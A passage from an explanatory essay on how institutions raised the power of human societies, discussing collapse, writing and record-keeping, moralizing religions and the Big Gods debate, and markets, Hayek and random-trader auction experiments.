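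Collapse could be fast. Kemp imagines a woman born in 360 CE in a prosperous town in Roman Britain, with coins, bathhouses and soldiers. By the time she was sixty, Britain had no large towns, no currency and no Roman administration. People's inherited abilities could not have changed noticeably in one lifetime, so much of Roman Britain's power must have depended on arrangements that people stopped maintaining. In southern France, local institutions outlived the imperial government, so an aristocrat there would have noticed little change over the same years except that he paid his taxes to someone else.

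After cavalry spread, the largest empires stayed at around three million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, although few of them lasted more than a couple of centuries. New rulers kept rebuilding on the same scale, which suggests that the knowledge of how to run an empire usually survived the fall of any one of them. Rome, for example, left laws, records and a written language, and dozens of later kingdoms and empires took it as their model. Such knowledge did not survive the fall of Cahokia. Nobody built another city there, and the Native Americans of the area have no stories about it.

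## Did writing and record-keeping multiply what states could do?

Cahokia, unlike Rome, had no writing to preserve what its people knew about running a city. Writing may also have helped states grow, by letting officials keep track of more people and goods than anyone could remember. If so, it supports the argument about institutions, because it greatly increased the power of people whose brains had hardly changed.

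### What a record does that memory cannot

Suppose the temple in an early city collects barley from 400 households and keeps no written records. Each household makes three deliveries a year, so the storekeeper has 1,200 deliveries to remember. Even if he remembers 99 per cent of them correctly, he will get 12 wrong every year. When a farmer insists that he paid in the spring and the storekeeper disagrees, a judge has only their conflicting accounts to go on. If the storekeeper dies, his successor won't know which households still owe barley.

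With a marked clay tablet for each household, the storekeeper doesn't have to remember the deliveries. A judge can look at the farmer's tablet, and a new storekeeper can take over the whole set. The temple can also add up the tablets. If they show that 104,000 of the 120,000 litres due have arrived, the temple knows before the barley runs out that it can feed 142 labourers for a year at two litres a day each, not the 164 it had planned for.

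Records also show people how others have behaved, which, as North pointed out, makes cooperation easier. A band of 30 people contains 435 pairs, and its members can remember who has cheated whom. Four hundred households form 79,800 pairs, but if they all deal with the storehouse, it needs only 400 accounts. *The role of writing and recordkeeping* (2013) argues more broadly that records help large groups cooperate by supporting reciprocity, reputation, the enforcement of norms and even shared identity.

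### Do records make people more trustworthy?

Economists have tested part of this in the laboratory with the trust game. An investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter increases the sum, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Both can gain, but only if the investor expects the trustee to return a fair share.

In *Recordkeeping Alters Economic History by Promoting Reciprocity*, Basu, Dickhaut and colleagues (2009) had people play this game repeatedly with several partners, and let some players keep records of past dealings. Records made it easier to build a reputation and much less risky to deal with strangers. The players' memories were no better, so the difference came from information stored outside their heads.

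A later experiment with 64 undergraduates had the opposite result. In *An experimental analysis of the effect of recordkeeping over direct reciprocity*, players could respond only to what their own partner had done, so they could not build a wider reputation. Everyone first played from memory. One group then played again knowing that both they and their partners could take notes, while a control group continued from memory. Investors who could take notes sent less on average than before, while those in the control group sent more. Trustees in the group with notes also returned less. The proposed explanation is that feeling watched made people less willing to repay trust for its own sake.

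The two results are compatible. Records seem to help when people have many partners to choose from and reputations to protect, and may do harm when two people would otherwise rely on goodwill. A state mostly deals with people who don't know its officials personally, so its situation is closer to the first. But these were short games among players who took their own notes, whereas a temple could also punish people who didn't pay.

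### From tokens to tablets

The oldest known accounting records are small clay tokens, which people in the Near East were using by about 8000 BCE. Each token stood for a quantity of something, such as a measure of grain. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) describes how tokens gave way to writing in Mesopotamia.

Shortly before 3300 BCE, officials began to enclose sets of tokens in hollow clay balls and roll carved cylinder seals over the surface. Nobody could then change the count without breaking the ball, so the ball could settle a dispute. Checking the count also meant breaking the ball, so officials pressed the tokens into the wet outer surface of some balls before sealing them inside. These marks made the tokens unnecessary, and flat tablets replaced the balls. The tablets carried marks for numbers, sometimes with a picture-like sign for the goods.

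Around 3300 BCE, scribes in Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, developed a much fuller system called proto-cuneiform. Between 3,000 and 5,000 of the earlier texts survive. Benati and colleagues describe them as overwhelmingly administrative, and most of the rest are word lists. Over the next few centuries, the accounts came to cover more kinds of activity, and the farming operations they record became perhaps ten times as large.

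The link between tokens and numbers is fairly secure, because the marks that tokens left on the clay balls match the number signs on the early tablets. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat also argued that the shapes of more elaborate tokens became the signs for particular goods, such as sheep or oil. Critics say that few of these tokens closely resemble the later signs. They also doubt that a given shape meant the same thing across thousands of years and a very large area.

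People used tokens across Mesopotamia and western Iran, but many cities there never developed writing and went no further than tablets with numbers. Towns in the north still managed their stores with seals and tokens centuries after scribes in Uruk began to write. Some societies also invented writing for purposes other than accounting. The Maya and Aztecs used it to advertise the rank and achievements of their rulers, and much early Egyptian writing was ceremonial.

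### Did writing make Mesopotamian states stronger?

Benati and colleagues compared 32 polities in Mesopotamia and western Iran at 50-year intervals from 3450 to 2900 BCE. Those that adopted writing put up more and larger government buildings and were more likely to have several levels of officials. But the team found that writing had no effect on coercive power. Signs of military strength were instead associated with the earlier stages of record-keeping. If this is right, writing helped states to organise labour and supplies but did little to help them win battles, at least in its first few centuries.

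Strong states might simply have been more likely to adopt writing. Uruk was by far the largest polity in the region when its scribes invented writing, which suggests that size mattered at first. After that, neither a polity's size nor its distance from Uruk explains whether it adopted writing. Southern cities governed by temples did, while places under clan leaders or other secular rulers kept their older methods.

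Benati and colleagues explain this by how temples worked. A clan leader could rely on family ties to make people meet their obligations, but a temple employed scribes, priests and administrators who weren't related to one another, so it needed more formal records of who owed what. On this account, whether a new technology was useful depended on an existing institution. But temple rule could also have produced both the writing and the great buildings, in which case writing contributed less than it seems to have. The team acknowledges that evidence this old doesn't allow a clean test of cause.

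### Which came first, writing or the state?

States can form without writing. The Inca had no script, and neither did the Asante, who built a powerful state in what is now Ghana. But writing and states usually go together. In the sample Opie and Atkinson used for this question, 21 of 27 states had writing, compared with 16 of 147 other societies.

Their family tree of languages, which they also used to test Scott's theory about grain, lets them estimate whether writing or states tended to come first. It seems that either could. The estimated rate at which societies became states was 0.02 without writing and 0.17 with it. The rate at which they adopted writing was 0.01 for societies that weren't states and 0.15 for those that were. Once a state had writing, its estimated chance of losing it was zero.

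Taxes appear to have come before writing. In the model, societies that raised taxes adopted writing at a rate of 0.06, while the rate was zero in those that did not. Together with the earlier finding that grain preceded taxation, this suggests that people first grew a crop officials could measure, officials then taxed it, and scribes later recorded the tax. That fits the Mesopotamian accounts well.

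The evidence for the sequence is weaker than it sounds. The tax data cover few societies, and five of the 53 without taxes had writing. Most observations in the sample also date from 1800 to 1950 CE, as Benati and colleagues point out about earlier work that used it. By then, societies had long been borrowing scripts from neighbours, traders and missionaries. When Opie and Atkinson allowed for recent borrowing, the statistical support for a link between taxes and writing fell by about half, though it was still strong by their standard.

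### Do polities stop growing without better records?

A larger comparison suggests that records matter most at a particular stage of growth. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) uses Seshat data on 285 polities in 30 regions, with nine measures for each polity. Four measure scale: population, territory, population of the capital and levels of hierarchy. The other five cover government, infrastructure, writing, types of text and money.

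The team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measures that captures the most variation between polities. This sum captures 77 per cent of the variation and gives all nine measures similar weights, so it is a score for overall complexity. Turchin and others had already found this and concluded that all the features of complex societies tend to grow together.

Shin and colleagues looked at the next-best sum too, although it captures only 6 per cent of the variation. Its main weights are:

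- writing +0.31, money +0.28 and texts +0.24;
- territory −0.35, population of the capital −0.27 and total population −0.25.

This works as a balance score, which is higher the better a polity's records are for its size. If two polities are equally complex overall, but one has a large territory and no script while the other is smaller and has a literate government, the smaller one will have the higher score.

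As complexity rises, the average balance score falls, rises and falls again, because size and record-keeping don't always improve in step. Among the simplest polities, size grows faster than record-keeping. At a complexity score of about −2.5, which Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, record-keeping and money start to improve faster than size. At about −0.5, the Information Threshold, size starts to grow faster again. They infer that polities find it hard to grow beyond a certain point until they can handle more information.

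The Kansai region of Japan had a complexity score of −0.57 around 400 CE, just below the Information Threshold. By 500 its score had reached 0.20, and its rulers were beginning to register commoners and control them directly. By 600 its score was 1.64, and it had a national treasury and had adopted Chinese script and tax methods. The dominant clan's territory grew considerably during the same two centuries.

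Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, said in Washington State University's *Information tech played key role in ancient civilization growth* (2020) that ancient civilizations "ran into an information bottleneck" at a certain size and very rarely expanded further without something like writing or currency. The study is more cautious. It describes the thresholds as "elastic and porous frontiers", and its main results come from looking at the shape of the curves, not from formally testing whether growth stopped. A falling or rising balance score shows only which features were growing faster.

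The scoring may also have created part of the pattern. Once a society has a full writing system, its score for writing can't go higher, but its population can keep growing. The balance score would then fall even if better records had not helped the population grow. Shin and colleagues recognise that such a ceiling might explain why the most complex polities look so alike. They also found that another pattern in the data, a division of polities into two clusters, was probably a statistical artefact, caused partly because the coding starts at different stages in different regions.

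Another difficulty is that information systems did not help predict growth in the 2022 study by Turchin and colleagues. This counts against the idea that better records generally made states larger, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck. The study tested for an average effect across all polities, while Shin and colleagues expect records to matter mainly in the middle of the range. Someone could test this directly by checking whether writing predicts later growth only among polities between the two thresholds.

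The pattern is also much clearer in Europe, Asia and Africa than in the Americas, where most of the polities in the sample never reached the Scale Threshold. Cahokia came close, with a complexity score of −2.57 around 1200 CE. Shin and colleagues suggest that societies in the Americas stayed too small to have much need for writing, perhaps because they lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads. But the sample covers only six American regions and leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and the large Mexican city of Teotihuacan. Leaving out the Maya matters a good deal because they had a full writing system.

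### An empire on knotted cords

The Inca are the hardest case for the view that large states need writing. By the early sixteenth century they ruled about ten million people along the Andes. In Shin and colleagues' data, they are the only American society to pass the Information Threshold, with a complexity score of 0.02 in 1500. Yet the same data suggest that they built their empire without the information systems an empire was supposed to need. Their balance score was −2.26, far below the average for polities at any level of complexity.

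But they did keep records. Inca officials used khipu (also spelled quipu), sets of knotted cords hanging from a thicker main cord. On most khipu, the knots represent numbers in base ten. To record 243, a keeper tied two knots near the top of a cord for the hundreds, four lower down for the tens, and a single long knot with three turns at the bottom for the units. An empty space stood for zero. On some khipu, one cord shows the total of several others.

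The temple in the earlier example could have managed its barley with a khipu. 400 cords would hold an account for each household, and one more cord could show the total. A trained keeper could take over from a colleague who had died, and another could check the count in a dispute. After the Spanish conquest, colonial officials accepted evidence from khipu keepers about how much tribute communities had paid.

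The Inca's low balance score therefore reflects the measures more than the empire itself. Shin and colleagues measure information processing mainly by writing, texts and money, and the Inca had neither a script nor coins. If khipu could serve most of the purposes of written accounts, the empire is consistent with the view that large states need good records, but not with the narrower view that they need writing. The Inca also show that a state can grow very large without money. They collected much of their tax as labour, which officials could count in workers and days.

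Writing can still do things that numbers on cords can't, such as record laws, contracts and letters. Scholars disagree about whether any khipu also recorded words. Khipu depended heavily on trained keepers, too. Scholars can now read the numbers on most surviving khipu but usually can't tell what was being counted. The Inca empire lasted only about a century before the Spanish conquered it, too short to show whether its records would have let later rulers rebuild it as Rome's successors rebuilt parts of Roman government.

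## Did moralizing religions make large societies possible?

Records let officials check who has paid, but only where somebody keeps and reads them. No early state could watch every market stall or every loan between strangers. People who believe that a god sees them and punishes cheats may behave honestly even when no official is near. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues think such beliefs helped societies grow from small bands into empires.

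According to the Big Gods hypothesis, people everywhere readily imagine minds without bodies and see purpose in natural events, so they easily come to believe in spirits and gods. In some places they came to believe in gods who cared how people treated each other. Believers there cheated strangers less, which let them trade, farm and fight together in larger numbers. Their groups grew, and conquered or converted their neighbours. In North's terms, the belief is an institution that people enforce through their own consciences. It could increase a society's power without any change in inherited capacity.

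The hypothesis can mean that large societies could not form without belief in moralizing gods, or only that such belief helped them last. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) describes a shift from the first claim towards the second. In 2013 Norenzayan argued that moralizing beliefs drove the early growth of complex societies. By 2016 he and his colleagues described them as one of several things that helped existing complex societies grow further. If belief in moralizing gods appeared only after large societies did, the first claim is false, but the second could still be true, because an empire might adopt a new religion centuries after its founding and hold together longer as a result.

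### Do believers treat strangers more fairly?

The best evidence about how such beliefs affect behaviour comes from experiments with coins. The anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and his colleagues ran the first round with 591 people at eight sites (published in 2016). Lang, Purzycki and colleagues added more sites in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019), bringing the total to 2,228 people. The participants included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Turkana herders in Kenya, Hindus in Mauritius and Buddhists in Siberia.

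In the main game, each player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. One cup might be for the player and the other for an unnamed person of the same religion in a distant village. For each coin, the player privately chose a cup and then rolled the die. If one colour came up, the coin was supposed to go into the chosen cup, and if the other came up, it was supposed to go into the other cup. Nobody else knew which cup the player had chosen, so it was easy to cheat without being caught. An honest player would put about 15 coins in each cup. Chance often produces a split of 18 to 12, so that result doesn't show that any one player cheated, but a bias in the average of hundreds of players is good evidence that some of them did.

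The researchers also asked each player four yes-or-no questions about whether a particular god could and would watch people and punish them. Players who answered yes to all four had 26 per cent higher odds of giving a coin to the distant believer instead of themselves than players who answered no to all four, with a margin of error from 6 to 49 per cent. If a player without the belief would give the distant believer 13 coins out of 30, which is odds of 13 to 17, then 26 per cent higher odds would mean giving between 14 and 15 coins. When the choice was between a believer in the player's own community and a distant one, the odds of giving to the distant believer were 22 per cent higher.

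In a second game, players divided ten coins as they liked. Those with the strongest belief in a punishing god gave the distant believer about 1.25 coins more when the alternative was keeping them, and 0.89 more when the alternative was giving them to a local believer. Belief in local spirits, who cared less about how people behaved, had no such effect in either game, and neither did belief in a god who gave rewards.

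The results were much weaker for people of other religions. In the die game, belief in a punishing god did not reliably change how fairly players treated them. In the second game it seemed to make players more generous, but only after the researchers adjusted for how close players felt to the other group. The researchers had avoided groups in direct conflict with the players. So the experiments support the idea that belief in moralizing gods helps people trust distant strangers who share their faith. They give little reason to expect the same fairness towards strangers in general, which matters for an empire with many religions.

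The belief also may not have caused the fairness. Fair people may be more inclined to imagine a god who demands fairness. To test this, Lang and colleagues reminded some players of the punishing god, for example by having them play in a temple or at a table with religious pictures. These players gave distant believers no more than the other players did. Lang and colleagues suggest that most believers were already dividing the coins almost equally, which left little room for improvement. Even if they are right, the main result is still a correlation. All the players also lived in the modern world, where states and missionaries had long been active.

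### Which came first, the gods or the large societies?

Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) used the Seshat databank to try to establish whether large societies or moralizing gods came first. Their *Nature* paper, *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, covered 414 polities from 30 places, starting in 9600 BCE, according to Turchin, who was on the team. Moralizing gods generally appeared only after societies had passed about a million people. In the 12 regions with enough data for the main test, social complexity rose faster in the seven centuries before these gods appeared than in the seven centuries after. The team concluded that large societies did not need moralizing gods to form, though such gods might have helped to sustain multi-ethnic empires.

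*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) showed that the result depended on how the team had treated missing evidence. Of the study's 801 observations, 490 (61 per cent) contained no evidence either way about belief in moralizing gods. Whitehouse and colleagues had counted all 490 as cases where the belief was absent, without saying so in the paper. Most of the 490 came from societies of fewer than a million people, which seldom left written records. The critics included Norenzayan and Henrich, who had helped to develop the hypothesis, but anyone could check the point because the data and code were public.

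This choice can matter a lot. Suppose people in a region adopt writing in the fourth century of the record, and scribes immediately mention a god who punishes theft.

| Century | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Evidence of belief | unknown | unknown | unknown | present | present |
| Unknown counted as absent | absent | absent | absent | present | present |
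| If belief really began in century 2 | absent | present | present | present | present |

If a researcher counts "unknown" as "absent", the population grew a hundredfold before the god appeared and by only a fifth afterwards, so the large society seems to have come first. But if people had worshipped the same god since the second century without writing about him, the population grew fivefold before the belief and 24-fold after it, so the belief seems to have come first. Leaving out the unknown centuries doesn't show which came first, because belief is present in both of the centuries that remain.

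In the real data, Beheim and colleagues reversed the result by moving the first appearance of moralizing gods back by one century. This was enough because in six of the 12 regions the first record of these gods coincided with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries. When an empire took over Sogdiana in Central Asia, for instance, the databank switched from a local society of a few thousand people to an empire of about twenty million. The original analysis counted this jump as growth before the gods, although the empire and its gods had arrived together. For Hawaii, the databank dated moralizing gods to the arrival of Europeans, who wrote about them, but comparisons with other Polynesian islands suggest that Hawaiians had feared supernatural punishment for wrongdoing well before then.

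When Beheim and colleagues left out those six regions, complexity rose at about the same rate before and after belief in the gods appeared. They also estimated that the belief had probably emerged about 960 years before anyone recorded it. That estimate is uncertain too, because the data contain so few known absences that it is hard to tell when the belief began. Nearly all of the 311 observations with evidence recorded the belief as present, and only one of the 12 regions, the middle Yellow River valley in China, had a known absence recorded before the first appearance.

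### The retraction and the second attempt

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in July 2021. They accepted that they should have decided case by case whether the evidence justified recording an absence, instead of converting every gap to a zero during the analysis. Retraction Watch (2021), a website that reports on withdrawn research, wrote that the team's reanalysis had weakened their conclusions. In an update to *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, however, the team announced two improved analyses that supported their original finding. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, the corrected version of the paper, also says that fixing the errors did not significantly change the main results.

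The companion analysis, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), replaced the single question of whether moralizing gods were present with seven questions. Historians and other experts judged, for example, whether morality was the religion's main concern, whether punishment fell on the guilty person or the whole group, and whether it applied to rulers. A religion with all seven features scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score, so a religion that lacks three scores 0.125. The experts had to give written reasons for inferring that a feature was absent. If they had no basis for a judgment, they recorded the feature as unknown, and the team left it out.

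The team then used much the same method as in their work on war and the state. They concluded that moralizing religion did not drive the growth of complex societies. Warfare, supported by productive farming, seemed to drive both, which would explain why large societies and moralizing religions tend to occur together.

Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) argued in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft* that the question was still unresolved. They objected that Turchin's team had again filled most of the gaps in its data with absences, this time labelled "inferred absent". Turchin and colleagues replied that they had published hundreds of pages of reasons, which the critics seemed not to have read. For the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, for example, the team inferred that morality was not the main concern of religion, because no known pre-Christian polytheism in Europe put it first.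 But they also inferred that people there believed the gods punished oath-breakers, because similar oaths survive in many Indo-European languages.

This improves on assuming that a belief was absent because no record of it survives. The Paris Basin inferences, which extend over three thousand years, are still educated guesses about people who left no account of their beliefs. The revised analysis makes it less likely that strongly moralizing religions started the growth of large societies, but the evidence for the earliest periods is too thin to rule it out.

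### Punishing spirits, karma and Confucius

Weaker forms of the belief may have come much earlier. A 2015 study of Austronesian societies, which speak related languages across the Pacific and Southeast Asia, distinguished belief in all-powerful moralizing gods from belief in broad supernatural punishment. The broader category includes ancestors, lesser spirits and impersonal forces that punish wrongdoing. Scientific American reports that this broader belief appeared before complex societies in the region, while belief in the all-powerful gods appeared after them. A 2017 study of Viking-age Scandinavia found much the same. Each study covers only one part of the world, but both suggest that people could have feared supernatural punishment without believing in a Big God.

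The Seshat team's own counts fit this pattern. Among the older, local religions that experts could judge, they found no moralizing punishment in nine, a limited amount in 16 and a high level in two, so two-thirds had at least some. People in early Latium, the region around Rome, already had limited beliefs of this kind when they lived in small communities. But limited beliefs may have done little to make strangers honest. In a sample of 18 tribal cultures that Turchin and colleagues cite, people expected punishment for breaking taboos more consistently than for wronging each other. The older religions of the Americas fit the hypothesis worst. Of the seven in the sample, five had little or no moralizing punishment, and experts disagree about the other two.

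Hinduism and Buddhism connect morality with the supernatural through karma, which can bring good or bad consequences in this life or the next without a god judging anyone. Turchin and colleagues therefore counted karma as moralizing punishment, so their test was not biased towards religions like Christianity and Islam. Confucianism is a harder case for the hypothesis. Its followers cared a great deal about ethics and self-discipline, but the team found little or no clear evidence that they expected supernatural punishment for falling short. The Greek and Roman Stoics also had a demanding ethics that encouraged cooperation, and their philosophers disagreed about whether the divine order punished anyone. People can evidently teach restraint and duty without relying much on fear of the gods, though these examples don't show what most ordinary Chinese or Romans believed.

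### Did the gods help large societies last?

Some of the clearest evidence that religion helps groups survive comes from very small ones. *Evolution of Religious Prosociality* (Bownds, 2008) reproduces a result from a review by Norenzayan and the psychologist Azim Shariff. Among 200 communes in nineteenth-century America, the religious ones were about four times as likely as the secular ones to survive in any given year. The difference remained after allowing for the type of commune and when it was founded. But more committed people may have chosen to join the religious communes. Those communes also had shared rituals, which may bind people together whatever they believe about punishment.

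Unlike communes, empires conquered other peoples, so they came to contain more groups with little loyalty to each other or to the ruler, and harsh rule risked rebellion. Turchin and colleagues suggest that religions with moral rules for everyone, including rulers, eased these conflicts and so helped the empires that adopted them early. This is close to the later version of the Big Gods hypothesis, although the same researchers reject the earlier version. The idea is plausible, but their statistical results give it little support. A more direct test would compare how long otherwise similar empires lasted with and without such religions.

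Moralizing religions might also have spread without making states any stronger. In a comment on the team's work, the historian Alan Strathern points out that a religion promising justice after death is hard to discredit. If an army prays for victory and loses, its soldiers can still expect their reward in the next life. This advantage could help such a religion outlast its rivals.

Most moralizing religions appeared too late to have contributed much to the early growth of human power. Egypt is the main exception, since morality was a central concern of its religion by the third millennium BCE. Mesopotamia and northern India were the next regions to adopt strongly moralizing religions, nearly two thousand years later, and most others did so after 1 CE. Those later regions included northern China and Italy, which adopted such religions after Qin had unified China and Rome had conquered the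 Mediterranean. By 1 CE, energy use per head in the Western core was already close to Morris's limit for societies without fossil fuels.

Over the next seventeen centuries, Christianity, Islam and Buddhism spread across much of the world, but energy per head hardly rose above that level. Religion may have done more to enlarge the groups that people would trade with, pay taxes for and fight for. The coin experiments make this believable, at least among people who shared a faith, but they don't show how much larger or longer-lived it made any state.

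## Can markets work out what no single mind could?

People who trust one another enough to trade can also stop making everything for themselves. In *Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith thought that dividing up work had done more than anything else to make labour productive, and used pin-making as his example. An untrained man working alone could hardly make one pin a day, and certainly not twenty. Smith's chapter *Of the Division of Labor* compares him with ten workers in a small workshop, who each did at most two or three of the steps. Together they could make 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each.

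Each worker therefore made at least 240 times as many pins as he could have made alone, and perhaps 4,800 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the man working alone also lacks training and machines. But none of the difference comes from inborn ability. Like Smith, Becker and Murphy assume in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994) that workers start out alike and become different by specialising. A surgeon, for example, operates better than a general doctor largely because he operates more often.

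### What limits specialisation?

Smith thought specialisation depended mainly on the size of the market, since a village can't keep a full-time pin-maker busy. Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually a tighter limit in the modern world. They treat everyone who contributes to a product as a team, whether or not they work for the same firm. What each member produces, after costs, is:

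y = B(H, n) − C(n)

Here n is the number of people in the team and H is general knowledge. B is output per member, which rises with n and H, and C is the coordination cost per member, which rises with n.

Suppose B is 10 × √n and C is n. Someone working alone produces 10 − 1 = 9. In a team of 25, each member produces 50 − 25 = 25, the most possible at any team size. In a team of 100, coordination uses up everything the members make. A market of a million people would therefore still contain teams of 25. If coordination took half as much from each member, the best team would have 100 members producing 50 each. If instead knowledge doubled B, the best team would also have 100 members, each producing 100.

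Coordination is difficult because people shirk when they get only a small share of the result, hold out for more when others can't finish without them, and misunderstand each other. Becker and Murphy say how difficult it is also depends on whether workers trust each other, someone enforces contracts, and governments keep laws stable. These are institutions in North's sense, and in this model they raise output without making anyone more intelligent.

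Knowledge has its own effect on specialisation. Probably no more than 15 per cent of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent of American doctors in the late twentieth. Becker and Murphy attribute much of this kind of change to the growth of knowledge. Good institutions can't do much to combine specialised knowledge that nobody has yet, which may be why Rome never got far above 30,000 kilocalories per head despite its busy markets and courts.

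### Hayek and the price of tin

Most members of such a team never meet. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how they can still coordinate their plans.

Hayek started from the fact that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. It changes constantly, so a central office would often be acting on old reports. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions. But they also need to know how their decisions affect everyone else. Dourado's summary of *The Use of Knowledge in Society* describes this need as one for a digest of other people's knowledge that can leave out the reasons. Hayek argued that a price is such a digest.

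His example was tin. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a valuable new use for it. People who use tin only need to know that the price has gone up, not why.

Imagine tin costs 10 a kilo and three firms use it. The first could replace a kilo of tin with something else for 11, the second for 14 and the third for 30. If the price of tin rises to 13, the first firm switches and the other two keep buying tin. The remaining tin goes to the firms that would find it hardest to replace, although nobody has compared the three. The first firm's switch may then raise the price of the substitute, so other firms use less of that too.

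Real prices summarize information imperfectly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets with human traders. Prices in those markets reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the traders' private information.

### Could a planner do the same?

Hayek was responding to the economist Oskar Lange, who defended a form of socialism that kept prices. Lange proposed that a planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them for goods that ran short and lowering them for goods that piled up. Managers of public factories would respond to these prices as private owners do. This was a strong reply because Lange accepted that people need prices and denied only that private owners must set them.

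In the 1960s Lange went further and argued that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell later developed the case for planning by computer and wrote a direct reply to Hayek. The calculations are certainly possible. Suppose an economy has ten million products, each made directly from a hundred others. A table of these inputs would contain a billion numbers. Working out how much of each product to make for a given list of final goods might take fifty passes through the table, or fifty billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in minutes or less.

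The harder problem is getting accurate numbers into the table. A factory manager who wants an easy target has good reason to understate what his factory can do. Becker and Murphy add that people acquire specialised knowledge only if they expect to gain from it, so planners can't assume it already exists to be collected. Planners can reply that tills and sensors now record much of what managers once had to report, and that large firms already plan internally. But those firms can check their plans against outside prices, which a planner for the whole economy can't do.

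The historical evidence is thin. Becker and Murphy admit that nobody has systematic evidence on whether workers were less specialised in the communist economies of Eastern Europe. They do say that firms there were very large and made an extreme share of their own supplies, as one would expect if dealing with other firms was difficult. Computers have greatly weakened the objection that a planner couldn't do the arithmetic, but they have done less to solve Hayek's problem of where the planner would get the knowledge.

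### Traders with no intelligence

If markets work largely through prices, traders may not need to be very clever. Economists can test this in a double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers make asks, and a trade happens whenever a bid and an ask meet. Most stock exchanges use some version of it.

The economist Vernon Smith ran a series of such auctions and published the results in 1962. In one, he gave each of 11 buyers a private value for a good and each of 11 sellers a private cost. Theory predicted six trades at $2.00, the price at which there would be as many willing buyers as willing sellers. Nobody in the room knew this figure. The first trade was at $1.70, but within five rounds nearly all the trades were close to $2.00.

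Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder wanted to know how much of this success was due to the traders. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls teaching a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote trading programs and challenged him to write one too. He and Gode wrote a one-line strategy that picked a price at random. When a market made up entirely of copies of this program did about as well as a market of people, they assumed they had made a mistake and spent months looking for it.

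Gode and Sunder published the experiment in 1993. Each simulated market had six buyers and six sellers, all of them programs that chose whole-number prices between 1 and 200 at random, with no memory or strategy. In one version, they could bid or ask any price in that range. In the other, buyers could not bid more than the good was worth to them, and sellers could not ask less than it cost them. Gode and Sunder compared both versions with markets of business students trading under the same rules, using five different sets of values and costs. Each trading period lasted 30 seconds for the programs and four minutes for the students.

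Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, reports the average efficiency, meaning the traders' total profit as a share of the most they could have made together:

| Traders | Efficiency (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Random, free to trade at a loss | 78.3 |
| Random, unable to trade at a loss | 98.7 |
| Business students | 97.6 |

Gode and Sunder concluded that human motives and cognitive abilities had an effect of "second-order magnitude at best".

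### A double auction by hand

A smaller market, from *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), shows why random bids work so well. It has four buyers, who value the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once, so the most they can gain together is (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120.

Suppose the traders bid at random but never at a loss:

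1. The seller with a cost of 45 asks 120, and the buyer with a value of 100 bids 62.
2. The seller with a cost of 30 asks 58. This is below the standing bid, so the two trade at 62. The buyer gains 38 and the seller gains 32, or 70 in all.
3. The buyer with a value of 90 bids 74, and the seller with a cost of 45 asks 71. They trade at 74, for a total gain of 45.
4. The buyer with a value of 70 bids 67, and the seller with a cost of 65 asks 66. They trade at 67, for a total gain of 5.

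The remaining buyer will pay at most 50 and the remaining seller wants at least 85, so trading stops. Trading has produced the full 120, although nobody was aiming for it.

The total gain is the same whichever of the three keenest buyers trades with whichever of the three cheapest sellers. It falls only if someone else trades in place of one of them. If the buyer with a value of 50 replaces the one with a value of 70, the market loses 20 and its efficiency drops to 83 per cent. But this is unlikely. If a seller is asking 45, a random bid from the buyer with a value of 100 has a 55 per cent chance of being high enough, compared with 10 per cent for the buyer with a value of 50.

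If traders are allowed to trade at a loss, all eight may end up trading. The total gain would then be the sum of the values minus the sum of the costs, 310 − 225 = 85, which is 71 per cent of the maximum.

Sunder attributes most of the efficiency to a few rules. Traders must honour their offers, and higher bids and lower asks take priority. In a simple model he and Gode analysed, random traders who avoid losses achieve at least 75 per cent efficiency on average under these two rules, however unfavourable the other bidders' values. Allowing sellers as well as buyers to make offers raises this minimum to 81 per cent.

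### How much do the traders contribute?

The result depends partly on the shape of supply and demand. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that random traders' average price can be far from the theoretical one when supply and demand aren't symmetrical. Suppose there are plenty of sellers, each with a cost of 50. Competition ought to push the price down to 50, but random sellers choose asks anywhere from 50 upwards, so nearly every trade happens above 50. The goods may still go to the right buyers, so the problem is more with the prices than with the efficiency. Cliff and Bruten designed slightly cleverer traders that adjust their profit margins in response to recent offers, and these found the right price more reliably.

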